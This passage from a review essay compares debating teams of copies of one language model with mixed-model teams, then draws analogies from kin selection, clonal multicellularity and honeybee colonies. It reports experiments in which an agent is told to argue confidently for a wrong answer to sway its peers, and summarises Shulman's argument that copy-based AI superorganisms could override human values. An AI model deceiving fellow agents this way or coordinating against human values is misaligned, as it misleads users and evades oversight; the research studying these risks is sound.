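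No debating rule can help when none of the agents starts with the right idea. Li and colleagues examined 100 failed debates by hand and attributed 65 to agents reinforcing one another's wrong assumptions. In another 17, a right answer came up but the final selection missed it. That leaves at most 18 in which an agent gave up a right answer under pressure or the discussion deteriorated. For copies of one model, then, shared mistakes may matter more than conformity.

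### Mixed teams against teams of copies

Different models should be less likely than copies of one model to make the same mistake, and an agent that alone has the right answer may be harder to sway if it was trained differently from the others. Ferreira and colleagues found some support for this. Mixed teams overturned 63.7 per cent of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9 per cent for teams of copies. Part of the difference may arise because the outvoted member of a mixed team is sometimes the strongest model.

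But a team that corrects itself more often does not necessarily beat a team of copies of its best member. Li and colleagues tested mixed teams of small models with three debate methods: the method of Du and colleagues, one in which agents argue opposite sides, and one in which each agent uses a different reasoning technique. The table compares the mixed teams with the worst and best teams of copies.

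| Way of debating | Questions | Worst team of copies | Mixed team | Best team of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues' method | Text | 63.6 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Opposite sides | Text | 45.9 | 62.4 | 66.2 |
| Different techniques | Text | 54.1 | 66.3 | 67.0 |
| Du and colleagues' method | Images and text | 29.3 | 61.9 | 62.6 |
| Opposite sides | Images and text | 27.3 | 49.6 | 46.0 |
| Different techniques | Images and text | 26.3 | 58.3 | 63.2 |

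The mixed team beat the best team of copies in one of six rows, tied with it in another, and fell between the worst and best teams of copies in the other four. It was usually much closer to the best, which is useful if you don't know in advance which model is best. On the image questions, a team drawn from a pool that included a very weak model came within a point of the best team of copies when it used the method of Du and colleagues.

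Bertalanič and Fortuna tested two mixed groups of ten agents, with five from each model. The group of Qwen and Llama scored 33.7 per cent on the maths problems, far below the 58.8 per cent of ten debating copies of Qwen, and 48.3 per cent on multiple choice, compared with 60.7. The group of Llama and Ministral also did worse on multiple choice, with 48.0 per cent against 62.0 for Ministral alone. On maths, however, it scored 62.0 per cent, compared with 39.3 for ten copies of Llama and 20.7 for ten copies of Ministral.

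The researchers report that mixed teams did worse than their best member in 6 of 8 comparisons. In 4 of the 8, the agents revised alone instead of debating. Counting only the debates, mixed teams did worse in 3 of 4.

The one success is hard to interpret. Ministral did exceptionally badly on maths when it debated with itself, so its score of 20.7 per cent is easy to beat. A fairer comparison is with ten copies of Ministral revising alone, which scored 48.3 per cent. The mixed team still scored almost 14 points higher than that, and its ten agents scored 12 points more when they debated than when they revised alone. The share of problems that at least one agent had solved rose from 54 to 67 per cent during the debate, so the agents also found answers that none of them had at the start. According to the researchers, though, the mixed-team tests were a single run of 100 problems, and the same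 pair lost badly on the other task.

### An honest stranger and a hostile one

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, report a much larger benefit from mixing models. Three agents debated 262 hard competition-style maths problems for five rounds, and the researchers repeated each debate three times. One panel had three copies of Llama-3.1-70B, and another had two copies and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The researchers scored only the Llama agents, to see how gpt-oss-120b affected them.

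The Llama agents finished with 42 per cent of their answers right when they debated copies of themselves and 71 per cent when the panel included gpt-oss-120b. After the first exchange among copies, 1.3 per cent of the Llama answers had changed to the right answer and 11.0 per cent to a wrong one, though some of those agents had been wrong already. With gpt-oss-120b in the panel, 27.3 per cent had changed to the right answer and 14.8 per cent to a wrong one.

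This is good evidence that agents can learn from a different model in a debate. It is weaker evidence that diversity helps, because gpt-oss-120b may simply be better at maths. The main comparison doesn't include a panel of three copies of gpt-oss-120b, which might have beaten the mixture. The temperature was also zero, so the Llama copies probably began with nearly the same answers and had little to discuss. With GPT-4.1 in place of Llama, the share of answer changes that ended in a wrong answer fell less, from 74 to 59 per cent.

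Agents that change their answers in response to a better model can also be misled by a hostile one. In a third panel, the researchers told gpt-oss-120b to commit to a particular wrong answer, argue for it briefly and express no doubts. The Llama agents changed their answers about as often as they had with the honest newcomer, but 90 per cent of the changes were to a wrong answer, and their final accuracy fell to 22 per cent.

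Nilayam and colleagues calculate the probability of hostility above which it is better to keep a newcomer out. They use the share of changes that end at a wrong answer, which the honest newcomer lowered by 54 points and the hostile one raised by only 1, giving a threshold of about 98 per cent. Final accuracy is a better guide, because the share of changes ending at a wrong answer was already 89 per cent among copies and had little room to rise. The honest newcomer raised final accuracy by 29 points and the hostile one lowered it by 20, which gives a threshold of 29/49, or 59 per cent. That is still high, but it applies only to this setting and to a crude attack on problems with checkable answers.

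An attacker can be another copy of the same model. The researchers gave one of the three Llama copies the hostile instructions and measured how often, on problems that all the honest agents first got right, at least one of them ended up wrong. That share rose from 13.6 to 30.8 per cent. With GPT-4.1 copies, it hardly changed on the same maths problems, from 8.7 to 9.1 per cent, but rose from 0.4 to 7.3 per cent on science problems.

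Replacing one of the two honest Llama copies with an honest gpt-oss-120b, while keeping the hostile copy, cut the rate from 30.8 to 6.1 per cent. The researchers conclude that a different model can defend a panel that already contains an attacker. However, the new rate counts gpt-oss-120b's answers as well as the remaining Llama agent's, so some of the improvement may come from replacing an easily swayed agent with a steadier one rather than from protecting the agent that stayed.

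### Less variety after a debate

Agreement can be a drawback in creative work. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a small model debate prompts such as a request for a scientific idea, then had the same model pick the best result. They ran each prompt many times and measured how much the results differed between runs, on a scale from 1 for five identical texts to 5 for five entirely different ones.

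Debate reduced variety in all eight combinations of model and task, though usually only slightly. The largest drop was for Gemma 3 12B on scientific ideas, from 2.69 for single answers to 2.44 after debate. Picking the best of five separate answers left variety almost unchanged, so debate, not selection, caused the drop. Copies given different personas started further apart but converged about as quickly. Variety rose well above that of single answers when each agent had its own style of thinking and read only the two responses least like its own.

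Debate did better when judged on quality than in the tests with right answers. An AI judge gave Qwen3-8B's scientific ideas 66.5 points for single answers, 67.2 for the best of five and 74.0 after debate. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the martingale result doesn't apply, because a story or an idea can improve gradually and is not simply right or wrong. But each debate produced 15 texts and best-of-five used only five, so the two methods didn't use equal compute.

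Mixing models doesn't necessarily prevent this convergence. When Bertalanič and Fortuna's mixed teams debated the multiple-choice questions, the share of questions that at least one of ten agents answered correctly fell from about 74 to 65 per cent. When the same agents revised their answers alone, it rose to between 81 and 85 per cent. Varied guesses can include the right answer by luck, so this share partly reflects how much the answers vary. Its fall suggests that debate reduced variety between models too. On the maths problems, the share rose during the debate.

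### The same models voting instead

Most of these comparisons are between debates among different models and debates among copies of one model. A user who has already chosen the models can also have them vote without debating. Ferreira and colleagues assembled 80 teams of three models and had each team debate for three rounds. No team included two models of the same generation from the same developer. They then took three separate answers from each model and counted the nine votes.

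Debate averaged 88.4 per cent and voting 89.4. Debate scored higher in 83 of the 320 team-task pairings, and many of the rest were ties. On a second set of questions, debate trailed by nearly the same margin. Teams of five agents drawn from four models did about as well with either method, and in one such arrangement debate scored 2.8 points higher on academic multiple-choice questions.

Debate improved on the agents' first answers, raising accuracy in ten mixed teams from 84.6 to 87.2 per cent after one exchange. Accuracy then stayed flat through five rounds. In 19 cases, weak or middling teams scored at least 10 points more on knowledge questions than their best member did with a single answer. But voting gained more than debate in those cases, an average of 16.4 points against 13.5, which fits the earlier results of Yang and colleagues.

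Mixed debates are often more accurate than one answer from one model, or than debates among copies of a weaker member of the team. They are usually less accurate than copies of the best member, and they tend to do slightly worse than a vote among the same models with the same number of answers. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models answering questions with a checkable answer. Debate may help stronger models more, since they might judge one another's arguments better, but on present evidence a mixed team is safer voting, or debating for a single round.

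## Clonal groups in biology and copies of an AI model

The idea that groups descended from one founder integrate more readily than groups of strangers comes from research on how animals, plants and insect colonies evolved. Cells and insects that could reproduce alone gave rise to groups in which most members never reproduce. A skin cell leaves no descendants outside the body it belongs to, and a worker ant usually raises her mother's offspring instead of her own. Natural selection favours individuals that leave more descendants, so biologists had to explain why it didn't eliminate the helpers.

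### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton argued in 1964 that a gene can also spread through relatives who carry it. Let $c$ be the number of offspring that a helper gives up, $b$ the number of extra offspring that the recipient raises as a result, and $r$ the relatedness of the two, which ranges from 0 for strangers to 1 for clones. A gene for helping spreads when

$$rb > c$$

Suppose an animal has two fewer offspring because it helps another. If the recipient is its clone, natural selection favors helping when the recipient raises more than two extra offspring as a result. If the recipient is a full sibling, with a relatedness of 1/2, it must raise more than four. If the recipient is unrelated, no number is enough. In evolutionary terms, a clone's offspring count as much as the animal's own, so clones have no conflict over who should reproduce.

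Hamilton's rule helps to explain major transitions, in which individuals that once lived separately become parts of a new individual. In *Relatedness and the fraternal major transitions*, Queller (2000) examined the origins of many-celled animals and insect colonies and concluded that high relatedness allowed cooperation and a reproductive division of labour in both. These transitions are called fraternal because the units that join are related. In an egalitarian transition, the units are unrelated. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* gives the example of the complex cell, which arose when one cell engulfed an unrelated one.

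Unrelated partners can therefore integrate too, but they have an extra problem to solve. According to *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the main question about egalitarian transitions is how partners that could each reproduce alone came to reproduce as one. When the complex cell evolved, one partner engulfed the other, which tied their fates together. A team of AI copies resembles a fraternal group, while a team of different models resembles an egalitarian one.

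### The monogamy hypothesis

Many insect colonies have workers that never reproduce. Boomsma (2009), in *Lifetime monogamy and the evolution of eusociality*, argued that permanently sterile workers have arisen only where offspring stayed with parents that mated for life. A worker who stays at home gives up $c$ offspring and helps her mother raise $b$ more. What matters is how closely she is related to her siblings, $r_s$, compared with her own offspring, $r_o$. Staying pays off when

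$$r_s\, b > r_o\, c$$

If the mother has mated with one male, a worker's average relatedness is 1/2 to both her siblings and her own offspring, so selection favors helping if it adds even slightly more siblings than the offspring she gives up. If the mother has mated equally with two males, $r_s$ falls to 3/8, and a worker who gives up three offspring must add more than four siblings. With a very large number of mates, $r_s$ falls to 1/4 and she must add more than six.

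Hughes, Oldroyd and colleagues (2008), in *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality*, used data on 267 living species of bees, wasps and ants to reconstruct how their ancestors mated. Females mated with a single male at all eight independent origins of worker colonies the researchers studied. Queens with more than two effective mates appeared only in lineages whose workers had lost the ability to become breeders.

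The ancestral pattern doesn't prove that single mating caused colonies to form. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* points out that if most ancestral species mated once anyway, the ancestors of the colony-forming species would have done so too. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show whether single mating came before colonies or evolved with them. This objection applies less to their finding about queens with many mates, which concerns what happened after colonies had formed.

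Biologists also disagree about whether single mating is strictly necessary. In the model of *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality*, colonies could evolve under double or even triple mating if they were productive enough, but only under single mating at the productivity observed in a living wasp. Boomsma (2025), in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, rejects another model of sterility at low relatedness, arguing that it describes situations that never occurred in nature. The comparison with AI requires only that high relatedness makes it much easier for colonies to evolve.

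### Staying together and coming together

Cells can form a group by staying together after division, which makes the group clonal, or by coming together after living separately, as slime mould cells do in harsh conditions. Fisher, Cornwallis and West (2013), in *Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity*, compared 149 species that form groups by staying together with 19 that form them by coming together. They recorded which lineages had become obligately multicellular, meaning they can no longer complete their life cycle as single cells.

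Nine of the 12 clonal lineages had made this change, and none of the five non-clonal lineages had. If the way a group forms made no difference, the chance that all nine would be clonal is less than 1 per cent. Clonal species also had about six times as many cell types and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells. Their groups contained about 100 times as many cells on average, but that difference could be due to chance, because group sizes vary enormously and many-celled life has had few separate origins. Clonality helps lineages make the change but doesn't guarantee it, since three clonal lineages never did.

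*Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* describes an experiment on two strains of yeast that were genetically identical except in how they form clumps. In the clonal strain, cells stay attached after dividing, while in the other, separate cells stick together. Every day the researchers selected for fast growth and then for fast sinking, which favours large clumps. Both strains adapted, the clonal one mainly by doing better as a group and the other almost entirely through faster growth of its cells.

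Groups that form by coming together can still perform well. In *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* (Driscoll and Travisano, 2017), clonal clusters of yeast assembled into larger groups that outperformed separate clusters, but this also let fast-growing single cells benefit from the group at the others' expense. Mixing can also harm specialisation. In *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, even a little migration between groups of simulated organisms substantially reduced their division of labour.

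### Honeybees with a dozen fathers

Uniform groups are not always the most successful. According to *Characterization of the Active Microbiotas Associated with Honey Bees*, a honeybee queen mates with 12 males on average. If the males contribute equally, a worker's average relatedness to her siblings is only about 0.27. Yet genetically diverse colonies cope better with parasites and disease and are more stable and productive. *Does Patriline Composition Change over a Honey Bee Queen's Lifetime?* reports that they also tolerate a wider range of environmental conditions.

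Much of the evidence is limited because earlier field studies compared honeybee queens within narrow ranges of mate numbers, as *Proceedings of the 2020 American Bee Research Conference* notes. But the benefit isn't confined to honeybees. *Experimental increase of worker diversity benefits brood production in ants* reports that making workers more diverse raised brood production. The paper also notes that lower relatedness, for example in nests with several queens, may lead to conflict among workers.

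Honeybee colonies became genetically diverse only after workers had lost the ability to become queens, so a worker who is less closely related to her nestmates can't leave to found her own colony. High relatedness seems to matter most when a group forms, and diversity can help later, once the members depend on one another. A worker's half-sisters may resist a parasite that she can't, much as one AI model may catch a mistake that another always makes.

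### What copies share and what they don't

Growing from one founder aligns the interests of a group of cells, because each cell's genes spread equally well through the others. The cells also inherit the same instructions. Fisher and colleagues think that a shared developmental history could help cells coordinate, for example in turning into different cell types. But they treat this as a mechanism, which doesn't explain why evolution favours cooperation.

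Copies of an AI model have the same weights, but their prompts can give them different interests. A gene for helping clones spreads because the clones carry it, but a set of weights becomes more common when its copies help each other only if people choose which model to run by how well its copies work together.

Agents can fail to coordinate even when their interests match completely. In the card game Hanabi, both players get the same score, as if their relatedness were 1, but agents from separate training runs misread each other's hints. Hamilton's rule doesn't cover this kind of failure because it predicts when natural selection favors helping and assumes that the recipient can use the help.

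In Anthropic's test with incompatible instructions, copies of the older Claude models mostly failed to make peace despite having identical weights. Clonal cells can't easily end up with incompatible goals, because the same genes build them and determine what counts as success.

Researchers who apply Hamilton's rule to machines have had to build in the shared interest themselves. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) replaces an organism's number of offspring with an agent's rate of completing tasks, and defines relatedness by the agents' tasks and goals. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) gives each agent a string of artificial genes, and sets its reward to its own payoff plus each partner's payoff multiplied by the proportion of genes the two share.

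In one of the paper's examples, two agents share three genes out of four and play a prisoner's dilemma. In the version above, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner 2. With the new reward, cooperating is worth $\tfrac{3}{4} \times 2 - 1 = 0.5$ points more than defecting, whatever the partner does. The agents cooperate when they share more than half their genes, and the superrational argument recommends cooperating above the same level of similarity. But a superrational player cares only about its own points, whereas these agents cooperate because the designer made them value each other's.

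Separately trained models are also only loosely comparable to unrelated animals. Such animals have a relatedness of 0, but the models share some conventions because their training text overlaps. Conventions can therefore spread without common descent, as customs do among unrelated people.

Hamilton's rule summarizes kinship in a single number, $r$. Describing the relationship between two AI agents takes at least three numbers: how much each gains from the other's success, how often they would make the same choice, and how often they would make the same mistake.

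### The experiments side by side

The table shows whether being alike helped agents in some of the experiments above. The last column compares copies with different models, or training partners with strangers, where the researchers tested both.

| Case | What was the same | What the task needed | Did sameness help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi (Hu and colleagues) | Reward and learning method, plus the training run in self-play | Matching | Yes: 23.97 points with a training partner, 2.52 with a stranger |
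| Giving the same answer (Ballestero and colleagues) | Weights | Matching | Yes: copies matched 72% of the time, different models 53% |
| Giving different answers (Ballestero and colleagues) | Weights | Differing | No: copies clashed 27% of the time, different models 9% |
| Sharing out eight targets (*Theory of Scene*) | Weights | Differing | Apparently, but only with a planning prompt and separate roles; no test of different models |
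| Two halves of a maze (Davidson and colleagues) | Weights | Pooling knowledge | Barely: fewer disagreements, but about the same score |
| Facts known to one member (Anthropic) | Weights | Pooling knowledge | Not enough: most models chose correctly in 17–36% of episodes; no test of different models |
| Exploring and crafting in threes (*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*) | Weights | Matching and differing | Yes for coordination, by 3.3 points; no for basic tasks, by 1.1 |
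| Voting on questions (Yang and colleagues) | Weights and prompt | Correcting errors | No: best score 65.5 for copies, 71.5 for different models |
| Overturning a wrong majority in debate (Ferreira and colleagues) | Weights | Correcting errors | No: copies did so 42.9% of the time, mixed teams 63.7% |

The two target copies in *Theory of Scene* are the closest parallel to a clonal body. A body's cells all carry the same genes but become skin, muscle or nerve because they receive different signals. The two copies likewise worked out the same division of labour, then took different parts because their prompts gave them different roles.

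A clonal body has no close parallel to the last two rows, because its cells don't vote on answers to questions. Honeybee colonies are a better comparison for those rows because they gain from having members that don't all fail in the same way.

### Who has applied the idea to AI

Shulman (2010) made the most direct argument in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, well before anyone built teams of language models. The paper considers software that emulates human brains closely enough to replace human labour. Such software would be cheap to copy, and the copies would diverge and interact with their "copy-relatives". Shulman argues that evolutionary pressures would favour superorganisms, groups whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the whole. He expects their internal coordination to increase the risk that they override human values, but thinks it could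 also help solve global coordination problems. In a seminar the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended the argument to intelligent programs in general and compared the resulting groups to social insects.

Copying a mind doesn't guarantee a common goal or common knowledge, though a summary of the idea on the forum LessWrong describes trillions of copies with both. If you copied a person who wanted to own a particular house, you would have two people who each wanted it for themselves. The copies would also stop having the same knowledge as soon as they had different experiences. Shulman's argument avoids the problem of conflicting goals by relying on selection, since groups whose members put the group first could outcompete the rest. Today's language models don't usually multiply or die out according to how their copies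 treat one another, so his argument applies more to a possible future than to present teams.

*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) draws lessons about AI collectives from major evolutionary transitions. It emphasises incentives, since these transitions set off trends towards cooperation, division of labour and the suppression of conflict. *Evolution of Collective AI Beyond Individual Optimization* (2024) comes closer to the idea that a shared nature helps agents communicate. Its simulated agents, modelled on clonal insects, first evolved individually to seek out chemicals. Agents that specialised in this could use the same chemicals as signals when in a group.

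Other work asks whether AI could undergo a major transition. An abstract reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* suggests that AI systems capable of evolving could shift the units on which evolution acts, and proposes controls on their replication. The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but thinks those who warn of it overstate how close it is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that uncertainty is no reason to delay precautions. This dispute is about AI systems that reproduce and compete, so resolving it wouldn't show whether two copies of a current model work together better than two different models.

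### Do copies integrate more readily?

The best argument for copies is that they share conventions before they communicate, while other teams have to develop them. In the mazes, copies disagreed less often than mixed pairs. A developer can also give every copy the same goal, which aligns them as completely as clonality aligns cells. Copies even have one advantage over clonal cells, because copying a file of weights normally introduces no changes. Cells mutate as they divide, and a mutant that grows at the others' expense can spread through the body. If the copies also have separate roles, they can divide work without much discussion.

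However, copies had little or no advantage in the fairest comparisons. They scored no better than mixed pairs in the mazes, and unequal ability within the mixed teams may explain part of their lead in the crafting game. Separately trained Hanabi agents also learned compatible strategies when trained with a large entropy bonus, so compatible training can provide much of the coordination benefit of shared weights.

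Insects and cells from one founder cooperate largely because their interests coincide. Shared weights don't give copies of an AI model coinciding interests, so the biological evidence doesn't show that copies will cooperate. Even if copies were excellent partners, the reason would be more like a common language than kinship. Designers can often provide a common language in other ways, such as a written standard for the team.

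Biology also gives little reason to keep a team uniform once it works well. Honeybee colonies became diverse after their members already depended on one another. AI designers could likewise settle the goal, roles and conventions first, then replace some copies with different models of similar ability. The mixed teams described so far mostly had to work out their conventions as they went, so their results may understate what a team built this way could do.
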